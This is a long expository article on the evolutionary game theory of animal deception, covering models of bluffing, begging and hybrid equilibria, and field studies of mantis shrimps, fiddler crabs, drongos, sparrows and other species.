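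Suppose winning the prize adds 10 to an animal's payoff and losing a fight subtracts 20. Without eavesdroppers, half the animals play hawk at equilibrium and a quarter of contests become fights. With them, the equilibrium is 50% hawks, 40% eavesdroppers and 10% doves, and 44% of contests become fights, because eavesdroppers replace most of the doves and fight more than doves do. Winning also becomes more valuable. An eavesdropper gives way to a hawk that won its last contest, so the hawk gains 10, but a hawk that lost must fight and loses 5 on average. Since 40% of opponents are eavesdroppers, winning rather than losing adds an average of 6 to a hawk's payoff in the next contest alone.

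No animal bluffs in this model, because every animal that acts like a hawk does fight. It is plausible that bystanders also encourage bluffing, but this is an extrapolation. The earlier threat game shows how it could work. In that game, 20% of weak animals bluffed for a prize worth 12. If bystanders later give way to any animal they have seen win, and this is worth 2 to the winner, the prize is in effect worth 14 and the bluffing rate rises to about 27%.

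Bystanders may also see a bluff fail. If a bluffer that flees from a strong rival loses 11 instead of 8 because bystanders remember its retreat, bluffing disappears. An audience can therefore increase or reduce deception, depending on whether it sees more successful bluffs or more exposed ones.

The cleaner wrasse, a small fish, eats parasites off larger fish but sometimes bites off their mucus or flesh instead. Other fish waiting for its services watch, and they prefer cleaners that have behaved well. Cleaners cheat less when these bystanders are present, according to the site *The EVOLUTION of MORALITY*, which cites a 2006 study by Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter. Biting a client is cheating in an exchange rather than false signalling, but a cleaner that behaves well only in front of future clients may also be misleading them about itself.

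Models of cooperation suggest that such double standards can be stable. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* compares "honest" players, who follow the same rule in public and in private, with "hypocrites", who cooperate only in public. Stability depends partly on the social norm, the rule observers use to decide who has a good reputation. Hypocrisy can be stable under 48 norms and honesty under only nine, although hypocrites achieve less cooperation. Refusing to cooperate with anyone is stable under every norm. McNally and Jackson, in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, argue that when animals cooperate only with partners that cooperate, selection favours cheats that can hide what they do.

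Reeve and his colleagues suspected that animals in large societies might evolve to deceive more than solitary ones, because more listeners overhear them. The cleaner fish are a reason to doubt that this conjecture holds everywhere.

Another conjecture is that flexible behaviour keeps dishonesty stable. If an animal lies only in certain conditions, such as when it is weak, hungry or unobserved, false signals can remain rare enough for receivers to keep responding. Suppose that half of all signallers are low types, that receivers respond as long as no more than 20% of signals are false, and that low types lie only when no bystander is near, which is one occasion in five. Then one signal in six is false overall, so receivers that treat all signals alike keep responding.

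But a receiver can often see whether bystanders are present. When none are, every low type lies and half the signals are false, so a receiver does better to ignore those signals and trust the rest. Low types then gain nothing by lying in private. Hunger or a hidden injury is more likely to keep dishonesty stable, because the receiver can't easily see it and so can't tell when to be suspicious.

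## Whether evolution reaches partly honest equilibria and stays there

When begging does little to reduce the beggar's fitness, the game has a partly honest equilibrium, but silence is also an equilibrium. Knowing that both exist does not tell a biologist which one a population would reach. The definition of an ESS does not cover how the strategy became common. Martin Nowak warned in 1990 that evolution need not tend towards an ESS, and Hamblin (2007), in *Exploring the dynamics of biological game theory models with genetic algorithms*, complains that the warning got too little attention. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, also object that finding an ESS shows only that a population playing it cannot be invaded, and argue that biologists should also study the path to an equilibrium.

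Where a population ends up often depends on where it starts. If nearly all drivers keep left, a driver who keeps right does badly, and the reverse is true if nearly all keep right. Both conventions are stable, and each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting populations from which evolution leads to it. A stable equilibrium may hardly ever occur if its basin is tiny.

### Two ways to follow a population

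Replicator dynamics is the standard mathematical method. Let x be the share of a population that follows some strategy, π that strategy's payoff and π̄ the average payoff in the population. The share then changes at the rate

x(π − π̄)

Strategies that earn more than the average payoff become more common, and those that earn less become rarer. If one strategy earns 0.02 more than its only rival, its numbers relative to the rival's grow by about 2% per generation. Signallers and receivers can have separate equations, with each side's payoffs depending on the current mix of strategies on the other side. Researchers follow many starting mixtures and count how many end at each equilibrium.

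Replicator dynamics has no chance events, and each extra strategy adds another dimension to the calculation. An individual-based simulation instead keeps a list of animals and their genes. It pairs the animals at random to play the game, lets those with higher payoffs leave more copies, and occasionally changes a gene. A genetic algorithm is a program of this kind that researchers use to search for solutions.

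Hamblin and Hurd (2007), in *Genetic algorithms and non-ESS solutions to game theory models*, give another reason to simulate. In many signalling games no strategy meets the formal definition of an ESS, because some situations never arise at equilibrium. If every animal threatens, for example, no animal has to respond to one that doesn't, so mutants that would respond differently do just as well. Such strategies can form an evolutionarily stable set, whose members have no selective advantage over one another and together resist invasion by strategies outside the set.

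### The dispute over threats

In 2000 Számadó showed algebraically that honest weak animals and bluffers could coexist in Enquist's threat game. In 2009 Szalai and Számadó used individual-based simulations to ask whether such mixtures would evolve. Számadó describes the design in his 2017 paper. The animals could follow eight strategies, including signalling honestly, showing the wrong signal when strong or when weak, always attacking, and always fleeing. Strength was inherited, so the proportion of strong animals could also evolve. Szalai and Számadó tried more than 10,000 combinations of prize and fighting costs.

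They found six main kinds of population that used signals. Two had no weak bluffers. In one of these, both strong and weak animals were honest, and in the other, all the animals were strong and used the two signals to show whether they would fight or flee. The other four had weak bluffers, along with different combinations of honest animals, strong animals that showed the weak signal, and cowards.

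The psychologist Peter Hurd and his group came to the opposite conclusion. Hamblin and Hurd had already run a genetic algorithm on Enquist's game in 2007, allowing all 324 possible strategies. An animal of a given strength can show either of two signals and answer each of its rival's signals in three ways, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 plans. A strategy has one plan for being weak and one for being strong, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 combinations. They simulated populations of 100 animals for 500 generations. They chose payoffs for which honesty was the only ESS, apart from a mirror image with the two signals swapped, and varied the initial share of honest animals from none to 75%. According to Számadó, no signalling equilibrium evolved from random or nearly random populations.

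Helgesen, Hamblin and Hurd (2013), in *Does cheating pay?*, then examined the bluffing mixture itself. They objected to the small set of strategies and the changed payoffs, and reported that results from their own genetic algorithm did not support stable deception in this game. They granted that ambiguous threats are intuitively plausible but wrote that "there remains no working game theoretical model of such a communication system."

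### Why random populations end up fighting

The payoffs Hurd's group used help explain this result. The prize is 100, a fight between equals reduces each one's payoff by 15, and a weak animal loses 70 when a strong one attacks it. An animal that attacks an equal therefore gains 35 on average. An animal that flees a rival already attacking does as badly as if it had fought and lost, and waiting carries a small extra penalty. If everyone attacks regardless of the signals, no animal can do better by switching strategy. Hamblin's thesis proves that the strategies that always attack form an evolutionarily stable set.

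Suppose half the animals are weak, and some follow Enquist's honest strategy while the rest always attack. If the attackers all show A, the signal of strength, the honest animals do better only when they make up more than 77% of the population. Below that, honest weak animals too often flee from weak attackers they could have fought on equal terms. If the attackers all show B, honest weak animals don't flee from them, and the honest animals do better above about 11%.

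Attackers ignore signals, so among themselves it makes no difference whether they show A or B, and the proportions of the two signals can drift. One honest mutant in a population of 100 fails whichever signal the attackers show. Honesty is an ESS here, but a population of attackers cannot easily reach it.

This also weakens Helgesen and colleagues' conclusion about deception. If a simulation doesn't produce honest threats either, bluffing may be absent only because there is no signalling to abuse.

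### Which assumptions decided the outcome

In a 2017 study, Számadó tried to find out which differences between the two groups mattered. He let the full range of behaviour evolve. Because his animals were weak or strong for life, half of their behavioural genes had no effect, and only 36 strategies, 18 weak and 18 strong, could be told apart. He used both groups' payoff tables and both kinds of starting population, either a random mix of all 36 strategies or only the eight from 2009. In the second case, mutation could still produce the others.

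He drew 500 combinations of prize and costs from each of the six regions where Szalai and Számadó had found signalling, and ran each one ten times. He also tested the twelve combinations that Helgesen and colleagues had used.

| Assumption | Szalai and Számadó | Helgesen and colleagues | Effect in the 2017 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies allowed | 8 | All | Small |
| Payoffs | Less for two animals that both flee | More for two animals that both flee | Less bluffing, but it did not disappear |
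| Starting population | The eight strategies | Random | Large: random populations mostly ended without signals |
| Prize and costs | Over 10,000 combinations | 12 combinations | Large: the twelve almost always ended without signals |
| Source of strength | Inherited | Fixed odds | Not tested |

When populations started with the eight strategies, honest populations were among the most frequent outcomes with either payoff table, and bluffing evolved more often than from random starting populations. The other 28 strategies did not generally destroy these populations when mutation introduced them, which answers much of the objection that Szalai and Számadó had considered too few strategies. Random starting populations reduced honest signalling at least as much as they reduced bluffing. Signalling almost vanished only when Számadó changed all four of the assumptions he was testing.

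The payoffs mattered most where bluffing had been most common. In one of the six regions, mixed populations went from almost completely dominant to almost completely absent under the payoffs of Helgesen and colleagues. Számadó also suggests that a mixture with both kinds of liar, weak animals that signal strength and strong ones that signal weakness, could explain why some song sparrows overuse threats and others underuse them. That mixture disappears under the payoffs of Helgesen and colleagues, although a similar one, with a different kind of weak liar, remains.

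The choice of prize and costs matters because threats are useful only when fighting is worth avoiding. In Számadó's three example runs, each from a different region, two strong animals that fight each lose between 13 and 24 on average, counting their chance of winning the prize. In the basic game of Hurd's group, they each gain 35.

Two features of the 2017 design limit what it can show. Számadó took his 3,000 combinations only from regions where signalling had evolved before, so the results don't indicate how often it would evolve across all plausible costs. He also made strength heritable in every run. In four of the twelve combinations from Helgesen and colleagues, a fight between strong animals costs no more than a fight between weak ones, so strength has no drawback and weak animals, the only ones that can bluff, should die out. Helgesen and colleagues had assigned strength by chance,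 which kept weak animals in the population. In at least those four cases, bluffing may be absent from the 2017 runs for a different reason than in the 2013 runs.

### Whether signals start from nothing

Számadó defends the restricted starting populations on biological grounds, arguing that nobody expects signalling to evolve from a random set of behaviours because informative cues come first. An animal about to fight has to move into position, and rivals that notice the movement can predict an attack. Szalai and Számadó suggested that threat displays are the "frozen" first steps of fighting techniques.

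Random populations are a doubtful test, because their animals are as likely to flee from signs of weakness as from signs of strength, which no species that fights has any reason to do. Hamblin and Hurd's populations also had only 100 animals for 324 strategies, so many strategies were missing at the start.

A history of cues is a weaker defence of the particular eight strategies, which already include animals that signal honestly and respond correctly, and animals that bluff. That history would justify starting with strong animals that visibly prepare to attack and rivals that sometimes retreat from them. Bluffers would then have to arise by mutation and spread. They probably could, since in Számadó's algebra the first bluffer has an advantage whenever the danger from strong rivals is small enough, but starting with bluffers assumes part of what a simulation ought to show. A better test would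 begin with the cue alone and use costs measured in a real species.

### Begging and the appeal of silence

Begging games have competing equilibria too. *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling* (Hamblin and Hurd, 2009) re-examines Johnstone and Grafen's model, in which most signallers are honest and a minority with different payoffs cheat. A genetic algorithm found another solution, in which nobody signals and every donor gives. Random populations were far more likely to evolve towards this solution than towards the signalling equilibrium, and animals do better in it because they get the resource without losing fitness by signalling. Hamblin also reports that changing the payoffs easily produced further solutions, even when the original equilibrium still existed.

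A hybrid equilibrium exists only if a parent that knows nothing about its child does better by keeping the food. Under that condition, universal giving is not an equilibrium, but universal refusal can still be one.

In the earlier example, where begging costs 0.11, needy children gain from begging only when more than about 18% of parents respond. This threshold rises to 35% at a cost of 0.22, the lowest at which begging is fully honest, and to 65% at a cost of 0.40. A costlier signal therefore needs more responsive parents before it can spread, but when no children beg, selection does not favour parents that would respond.

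### Cycles around the hybrid equilibrium

Kane and Zollman describe a 2010 result by Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman about a population in which needy children always beg, some healthy children also beg, and each parent either responds to begging or never gives. Under replicator dynamics, the population repeatedly circles the hybrid equilibrium and returns to where it started, a path called a closed orbit.

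The begging example shows how it happens. Half the children are needy, and at equilibrium 25% of healthy children beg and 50% of parents respond. If x is the lying rate and y the fraction of parents that respond, their rates of change are

for x: x(1 − x)(0.11y − 0.055)

for y: y(1 − y)(0.02 − 0.08x)

Lying spreads when more than half of parents respond, and responding spreads when fewer than a quarter of healthy children lie. A population that starts with a lying rate of 5% and half its parents responding goes through these four points in turn:

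| Healthy children that beg | Parents that respond | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | Begging is reliable, so more parents respond |
| 25% | 76% | Begging pays healthy children, so more of them lie |
| 58% | 50% | Begging is unreliable, so fewer parents respond |
| 25% | 24% | Begging no longer pays healthy children, so fewer lie |

The population then returns to the first line. It would have followed a smaller loop if it had started closer to the equilibrium, and a larger one if it had started farther away. Selection doesn't move it from one loop to another. Mathematicians call such an equilibrium stable but not asymptotically stable, meaning that a population that starts near it stays near it but never settles there.

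Other strategies don't break the cycle if they are rare. In the example, a child that never begs does worse, on average over a cycle, than one that begs only when needy. A parent that feeds silent children wastes food on healthy ones. Huttegger and Zollman found that nearby populations that include such strategies evolve back towards the mixture of the four main strategies.

Bluffing in threat contests doesn't cycle like this when the proportion of weak animals is fixed, because bluffers lower one another's payoffs at once and the lying rate moves straight back towards its equilibrium. False begging becomes less profitable only after parents have become less responsive, and by then lying has gone past the equilibrium.

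### What mutation does to the cycles

Closed orbits depend on selection acting alone, and slight changes to the equations can destroy them. Huttegger and Zollman (2016) added mutation and found an equilibrium close to the original hybrid one. The population spirals towards this equilibrium instead of returning to its starting point.

Mutation has this effect because it increases whichever strategy is rarer. If 90% of parents respond and one offspring in 1,000 switches strategy, nine times as many switch from responding to not responding as the other way round. In the example, mutation at this rate on both sides moves the equilibrium only slightly, to a lying rate of 25.2% and a response rate of about 48%. Small swings around it halve roughly every 260 generations, which is slightly less than one full cycle. Huttegger and Zollman got the same inward spiral without mutation from a version of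 replicator dynamics that Maynard Smith used, in which a strategy's growth depends on its payoff relative to the population's average.

### Which kind of signalling evolves more often

Kane and Zollman compared the basins of attraction of honest and hybrid equilibria in 1,000 randomly drawn begging games. In every game, fully honest signalling was an equilibrium and all payoffs lay between 0 and 1. For each game they followed 1,000 random starting populations for 10,000 generations under replicator dynamics. In almost half of the games, hardly any populations reached honest signalling. It evolved more often when the signal's cost was close to the minimum that honesty requires.

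They did the same for 1,000 games with hybrid equilibria, but for 50,000 generations, because evolution near a hybrid equilibrium is slow. Populations reached partial honesty far more often than they had reached full honesty in the first set, and most often when the cost of begging was low but not close to zero. As the cost approaches zero, so does the response rate at the hybrid equilibrium, which becomes hard to distinguish from an equilibrium in which parents never give.

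The comparison was indirect because these were different games, so Kane and Zollman ran a third set with their two-signal game. It has an honest equilibrium that uses the costlier signal and a hybrid one that uses the less costly signal. After 50,000 generations, the hybrid equilibrium had the larger basin in the vast majority of games, and the honest one did only where both signals cost very little.

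These results support the hybrid equilibrium over honest signalling with a costly signal, but not over every other explanation of reliable communication. Kane and Zollman point out that they compared only two mechanisms. They also used a single deterministic process without mutation, and treated parents and children as separately evolving populations, although the same animal is first a child and then perhaps a parent. Their model had only two levels of need and two responses. The choice of process can matter. *Basins of Attraction*, a paper on learning in games, finds that small differences between learning rules can accumulate where a game has misleading actions.

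Számadó's objection to random starting populations applies here too. A random draw makes parents that feed only silent children as likely to be common as parents that feed only begging ones. Drawing payoffs from between 0 and 1 also doesn't match how often those payoffs occur among real animals. Kane and Zollman's counts are therefore best read as a ranking of two equilibria under the same artificial conditions, not as the probability that a bird species will have partly honest begging.

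### Finite populations

Real populations are finite, and luck affects which animals reproduce. Because selection alone doesn't return a population to its old loop around a hybrid equilibrium, a run of chance events can move it to a much wider loop. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, studied this by simulating individual signallers and receivers in a differential-cost game like that of the green and dull males.

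Chisausky and colleagues simulated animals with inherited probabilities of signalling or responding, which mutation could change. Some populations began with honest signalling and others with none, and all evolved for a million generations. Populations moved towards the hybrid equilibrium where one existed, but swung around it irregularly and often drastically. Signalling had difficulty getting started in populations that began without it.

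The rate and size of mutations affected the width of the swings. Faster evolution on one side could also reduce the swings on the other, as in the begging equations. If parents adjust four times as fast as children, the swing in lying is half as wide for a given small swing in the parents' response, because parents correct a rise in lying before it goes far.

According to the dataset published with the paper (2024), the researchers tested whether a population had reached an equilibrium by averaging its behaviour over the last 200,000 generations and comparing the average with the predicted values, allowing differences of between 1% and 10%. A population that swings between very little lying and a great deal can therefore pass the test if its average is close enough to the predicted values.

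### The lying rate at any one moment

The average lying rate is predictable even when the rate itself keeps changing. In the begging example without mutation or chance, responsive parents multiply when the lying rate is below 25% and decline when it is above, in proportion to the difference. Their share returns to its starting value at the end of a cycle only if these differences cancel out, so the lying rate averages exactly 25% over a full cycle, however widely it swings.

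On the loop described above, between 5% and 37% of begging is false, compared with 20% at the equilibrium. A biologist who samples the population only once could therefore mistake the cycle for nearly honest signalling or for a system about to collapse. For part of each cycle, parents that respond to begging do worse than parents that ignore it. The belief threshold still governs the long-run balance, but it doesn't cap the false share at every moment.

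Following one population would rarely resolve this, because a small cycle in the example takes about 310 generations, or centuries for a bird that breeds once a year. Chisausky and colleagues thought that the swings might help biologists detect hybrid equilibria but might also complicate the search. Biologists could instead compare isolated populations of the same species, which may be at different points in the cycle. These populations should differ in how much signallers lie and how readily receivers respond. A single survey should show no consistent relation between the two, since the response rate in the example is 50% both when lying is lowest and when it is highest.

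## How often animals deceive

To measure how often animals deceive, a biologist has to know a signaller's true state without relying on the signal. This is difficult because hunger, strength and willingness to fight are hard to see, which is also why signals are useful. The best-measured cases involve weaknesses that a biologist can identify independently, such as a soft shell or a regrown claw, and false alarms, where an observer can look for the predator.

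Finding that animals deceive one another does not show that the deception is stable. Receivers may respond to false signals because responding still benefits them on average, as in the models. The deception may instead reflect an evolutionary lag, in which liars have changed recently and receivers have not yet adapted. Or physical constraints may prevent signallers from producing an accurate signal or receivers from detecting a false one.

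### Soft mantis shrimps

Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell described bluffing by newly moulted mantis shrimps in 1983. *Deception in Stomatopods* (Sunjian 1998), a page for people who keep these animals, explains the experiments. The test area held one cavity, occupied by a resident that either had just moulted or was between moults. The biologists then added an intruder, which had nowhere else to hide and tried to take the cavity. According to a student's summary of the 1983 paper (Mykietiak 2009, *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*), residents displayed in 15 of 17 trials when they had just moulted and in 4 of 19 when they had not. If the two groups were equally likely to display, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 experiments.

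The lying rate was therefore 88%. The experiment does not show what share of threats in the wild are bluffs, because the biologists decided how many soft residents to test. If a tenth of wild residents were soft and all residents displayed at these rates, 32% of threats would be bluffs. If a fifth were soft, 51% would be. The second figure is close to the one in an invented example for the model of Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, in which half of the threats were bluffs and most intruders still did better to leave.

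Many soft residents kept their cavities by displaying, and those that did not display were more likely to be injured and forced out. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of bluffing. Sunjian also reports that soft residents bluffed mostly at intruders of their own size or smaller and often abandoned the cavity to much larger ones, so the residents that did not display may have faced larger intruders and would have done badly even if they had displayed. A fair test would compare residents that faced intruders of the same size.

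An evolutionary lag is an unlikely explanation. Mantis shrimps moult repeatedly, so intruders have faced soft residents for as long as the species has defended cavities. A soft shell does not force a resident to display either, since two of the 17 did not. The case looks like the kind of stable mixture that Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons built their model to explain. The University of Rochester reports that Adams watched hundreds of contests in a Panamanian species, and that both the strongest and the weakest animals threatened. Unlike residents in the model, which know nothing about an intruder's strength, real residents seem to judge it by size, so they can avoid some of the most dangerous bluffs.

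None of this shows that threats lose their effect when bluffs become more common. A biologist could test this by comparing places or seasons with different numbers of soft residents. Intruders should attack more readily where a threat is more likely to come from a soft animal.

### Regrown and oversized claws

A male fiddler crab has one enormous claw, which he waves at females and uses against other males. If he loses it, he grows another of similar length that is lighter and weaker. Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported in 2000 that in some places as many as 44% of males of the species *Uca annulipes* had regrown claws, and that rivals did not seem to distinguish these from original ones.

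In 2009, Simon Lailvaux and colleagues tested how hard males of a related fiddler crab, *Uca mjoebergi*, could close their claws and how well they resisted being pulled from a burrow. Claw size predicted both only in males with their original claws. Males with regrown claws were at a disadvantage when defending a territory but not when looking for one, presumably because only intruders can choose whom to challenge.

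Crabs lose claws by accident and cannot choose from one contest to the next whether to look strong. Males with regrown claws are therefore a class that can produce a large signal with few resources, as in Johnstone and Grafen's account of dishonesty. The rate of claw loss determines their number, so there is no reason to expect them to do as well as other males. Physical constraint explains part of the case, since a crab can hardly test a rival's claw without fighting him. But it doesn't explain why the new claw grows long and thin rather than short and strong, and its length may well have evolved because it impresses rivals.

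The belief threshold still limits how common weak claws can be. If 44% of large claws are weak and the other 56% are true signals of strength, a rival gains by retreating as long as the burrow he gives up is worth no more than about 1.27 times (56/44) the harm he avoids. This assumes that he would beat every male with a regrown claw and lose to every other male. Where regrown claws are rarer, he should retreat even from more valuable burrows, so comparing populations could test whether crabs adjust to how common these claws are.

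In crayfish, the mismatch between claw size and strength affects ordinary males. *Research duo finds crayfish use deception to ward off other males* (Yirka, 2012) describes work by the biologists Michael Angilletta and Robbie Wilson on males that use the size of their claws to bluff their way out of fights. In a 2007 study, Wilson, Angilletta and colleagues staged contests between male slender crayfish, *Cherax dispar*, and compared five statistical models of what made a male dominant. In the best model, males with larger claws were more dominant, and claw strength made no difference. Muscle from male claws also produced only about half the force of muscle from female claws.

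These contests do not give a rate of deception, because claw size and claw strength both vary continuously and are only weakly related, so there is no point at which a claw becomes false. This resembles the continuous version of Johnstone and Grafen's argument, in which males of different strength can have claws of the same size. A related 2008 study of females found that claw size reliably indicated strength, so crayfish anatomy does not prevent claws from being honest signals.

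It is less clear what rivals gain by deferring to large claws. They may do better to retreat than to risk being crushed, even if only some large claws are strong. But if strength has no effect on who wins, a crayfish that ignored claw size would keep more territory, and an evolutionary lag becomes a serious possibility. Large claws might also help in a fight for another reason, such as reach. Bluffers may not know that they are weak. Angilletta, Kubitz and Wilson reported in 2019 that weak crayfish escalated fights as if they were strong. Enquist's game fits crayfish poorly, because in it each animal knows its own strength and a bluffer backs down when challenged.

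### The drongo's repertoire

Tom Flower followed 50 ringed fork-tailed drongos in the Kalahari Desert for eleven months. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reports that stolen food provided about a quarter of the birds' calories and that half of the thefts involved a false alarm. The false alarms had the same acoustic structure as the birds' real predator alarms, so a meerkat cannot tell them apart by ear.

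Because drongos also give true alarms, their victims can spend less time watching for danger and more time finding food. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes the same exchange for the pied babbler, a ground-feeding bird that gains protection from drongos but loses food to them. According to the University of Cape Town, drongos used false alarms most often to take small, low-value items from larger species, which defend their food well. The small size of the items also helps to explain why the victims keep fleeing when they hear the alarms.

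Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, recorded 688 attempted thefts by 64 drongos in 847.5 hours of observation, about one every 74 minutes. They do not report how many true alarms the drongos gave for each false one, so the proportion of false alarms is unknown. A rough calculation suggests that it could be well within what victims would tolerate. If half of the attempts involved a false alarm, a drongo gave one about every two and a half hours. Under the invented stakes used earlier for meerkats, running is worthwhile with up to 19 false alarms for each true one, so it would still benefit a meerkat if the drongo gave one true alarm every 47 hours. Drongos spend several hours a day with the animals they follow and give multiple true and false alarms in that time.

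The 2014 study also offers the most direct field test of whether deception loses its effect through repetition. Flower and colleagues gave a pied babbler some food, played it a drongo's alarm call, and timed how long it took to start feeding again. Each babbler heard three calls, 20 minutes apart, and went through this on four occasions at intervals of three days:

- On two occasions all three calls were the same, either the drongo's own alarm or its imitation of a starling's alarm.
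- On the other two, the first two calls were the same and the third was of the other kind.

The 22 babblers responded for less time by the third identical call, but when the third call changed, they responded for as long as they had at the start. Hunger or tiredness from running did not cause the decline, because either would have made the babblers react less to any sound. The response recovered whether the call changed from the drongo's alarm to the starling's or the other way round, so the babblers were not just more frightened by one of them.

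Drongos seem to vary their alarm calls to keep deceiving the same victims. An individual bird has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, 17 on average. Researchers recorded 51 types in false alarms, 45 of them imitations of other species. In 151 repeat attempts to rob the same victim, drongos changed their call about three quarters of the time, and were more likely to do so if the last attempt had failed. According to Science News, switching after a failure made the next attempt more than four times as likely to succeed. That comparison rests on 60 attempts and was not an experiment, so other differences between the attempts may have contributed.

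In a separate test with 20 babblers, imitated alarms kept the birds from their food for longer than the drongo's own alarm did. It made no difference whether the drongo imitated a babbler or a starling. Drongos that could imitate a victim's alarm still used that alarm more often against the victim than against other species. Flower and colleagues suggest that imitating the victim could be a reliable rule of thumb when the value of each call changes with recent use.

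Frequency dependence acts on each type of call separately, so a drongo with many calls can deceive more often than a drongo with one. If a babbler will respond to any one false call twice a day, a drongo with a single call can deceive it twice a day, and a drongo with 17 calls could in principle deceive it 34 times. Flower and colleagues doubted that this could last indefinitely, since victims may learn to discount all of a drongo's calls, and a species that recognises individual drongos could distrust a known thief whatever call it used.

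The experiment measured how individual birds learned over 40 minutes, and every call in it was false. It supports the assumption that false signals lose value as receivers hear more of them, but it does not show that drongos and babblers are at an equilibrium, because it did not vary the proportion of false alarms or follow changes over generations. The model that fits best is the one in which each new lie reduces the payoff of the next. The hybrid equilibrium fits less well because its receivers gain nothing on average by responding, whereas babblers feed better with a drongo on guard. An evolutionary lag is possible, but the victims' behaviour can be explained without one. A babbler could in principle learn to ignore alarms whenever it has food and a drongo is watching, which is when the false ones come, but this might get it killed if real predators also come at such times.

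### Suspicion in other species

Harmless snakes that imitate venomous ones provide another test in the wild. In 2001 David Pfennig and colleagues put out model snakes, some with the coloured rings of coral snakes and some without, at sites inside and outside the coral snakes' range. Predators avoided the ringed models only where coral snakes lived. Elsewhere, every ringed snake was harmless. The result fits the belief threshold, which a signal cannot meet if no sender is honest. Because the study compared places, it cannot show whether predators learned or inherited their avoidance.

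Some cuckoos appear to gain from having a rare disguise. Common cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the grey females resemble sparrowhawks, which makes small birds reluctant to approach them. Other females are reddish brown. Rose Thorogood and Nicholas Davies showed in 2012 that reed warblers that had watched their neighbours attack one colour of cuckoo became more willing to attack that colour but not the other. As more warblers learn to attack the common colour, cuckoos of the rarer colour do better.

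The warblers' response to cuckoo calls is harder to interpret. Female common cuckoos have a call that resembles a sparrowhawk's, which may distract hosts from their nests. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, played cuckoo and dove calls to two populations of oriental reed warblers with different histories of parasitism. Both populations left their nests more often after a female cuckoo's call than after the call of a male cuckoo or a dove. A warbler that hears many cuckoos might be expected to ignore the call, but ignoring a real hawk could get it killed, which is worse than losing a nest to a cuckoo. Without a count of the hawks at each site, nobody can tell whether warblers in the more heavily parasitised population respond to the call too readily or are sensibly cautious.

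Siberian jays defend themselves differently, by responding according to who is calling. They live in territorial groups and warn one another about perched predators, but intruding neighbours sometimes give the same warning when there is no predator, and then take the food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding jays in the field. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. Receivers that can sort callers in this way don't have to tolerate an average level of lying, because they can apply the threshold to each class of caller and respond to the classes that pass. Honest and deceptive callers then form a single mixture only for an observer who can't tell the jays apart.

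*Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (2023) reports that the rate of apparently deceptive alarms rose when competition for food was high, and that females gave the most. Receivers also responded most during intense competition, which does not fit the simplest account of frequency dependence, in which they would discount alarms at times when more of them were false. The researchers found too little evidence to conclude that the monkeys had any defence against deception. They acknowledged that the call might be a general alert or a sign of distress, in which case it may not have been false, and they had not done the playback experiments that would settle the matter.

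### Soft song in sparrows

Male song sparrows defend territories by singing, and a male about to attack often sings very quietly. This soft song takes almost no effort to produce, yet it is the only one of the birds' songs and singing patterns that reliably predicts an attack. Researchers have found the same in swamp sparrows and black-throated blue warblers. Retaliation seems to keep the song honest, as in Enquist's game, because a male that threatens may have to fight. Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017) found independent support for this mechanism in an aquarium experiment, *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, in which cichlid fish punished rivals whose facial stripes misstated their aggressiveness.

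The prediction is imperfect, and in 2014 Çağlar Akçay and colleagues asked whether the errors were random. They tested the same territorial males several times, scoring aggressive behaviour separately from threat signals, and found that both were consistent across tests. A male's aggressiveness score also predicted whether he would attack a stuffed sparrow more than a year later. Males also differed consistently in how much they signalled relative to their aggressiveness. Some regularly threatened more than their aggressiveness predicted, and others less.

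This finding does not show how often sparrows lie, because the researchers judged each bird against the average relation in the population, and some birds will always be above that average and some below it. Even a population of very honest sparrows would contain "over-signallers", though their excess would be small.

Akçay and colleagues proposed that sparrows differ in two personality traits, aggressiveness and one they called communicativeness. The rival explanation is frequency-dependent selection, which maintained both kinds of liar in some simulations of the threat game. The two explanations overlap, because a polymorphism maintained by frequency dependence would also appear as stable differences between individuals. The repeated tests do count against a mixed strategy, under which a male's earlier behaviour would not help predict his behaviour in the next test.

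If frequency dependence keeps several kinds of signaller in the population, they should have equal payoffs at equilibrium. Akçay and colleagues reported in 2015 that male sparrows that threatened less than their aggressiveness warranted had a survival advantage. This is evidence against equal payoffs, although over-signallers may make up for shorter lives by winning more mates or better territories. Direct evidence for frequency dependence would be that over-signallers do better in neighbourhoods where they are rare. Until someone finds this, stable individual differences are the simpler explanation. A physical constraint doesn't explain the behaviour well, because every male can sing softly, and neither does a lag in receivers, because rivals already respond to soft song with caution.

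### Mixture or noise

In most of these studies, honest signallers making ordinary errors could also produce an imperfect relation between signal and state. Searcy and Nowicki note that nobody should expect a perfect correlation, because animals make mistakes when they produce signals and biologists make mistakes when they measure them. A biologist may also have measured the wrong thing. If female frogs care about a male's age, a croak that predicts his size badly may still predict his age well. A species with fewer signals than states has to use one signal for several states. Birch points out that signals can therefore be ambiguous even when the sender is as informative as it can be.

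A hybrid equilibrium is particularly easy to mistake for noisy honesty, because the signal is a useful but imperfect guide in both cases and no particular animal has to be a habitual liar. The models do make different predictions about other things that a biologist could measure:

| What to measure | Honest signals with errors | Mixture of honest weak animals and bluffers | Hybrid equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
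| False signals | High types fail to signal as well as low types signalling, unless errors are biased | Only low types send them | Only low types send them |
| Response to identical signals | Every receiver responds | Every weak receiver responds | Some receivers respond and some do not |
| Receivers' average gain from responding | Positive | Positive | Zero |
| Effect of making a lie costlier | None | Fewer lies | As many lies and more responses |
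| After a disturbance | No cycles | A direct return to the old lying rate | Cycles, which may slowly die out |

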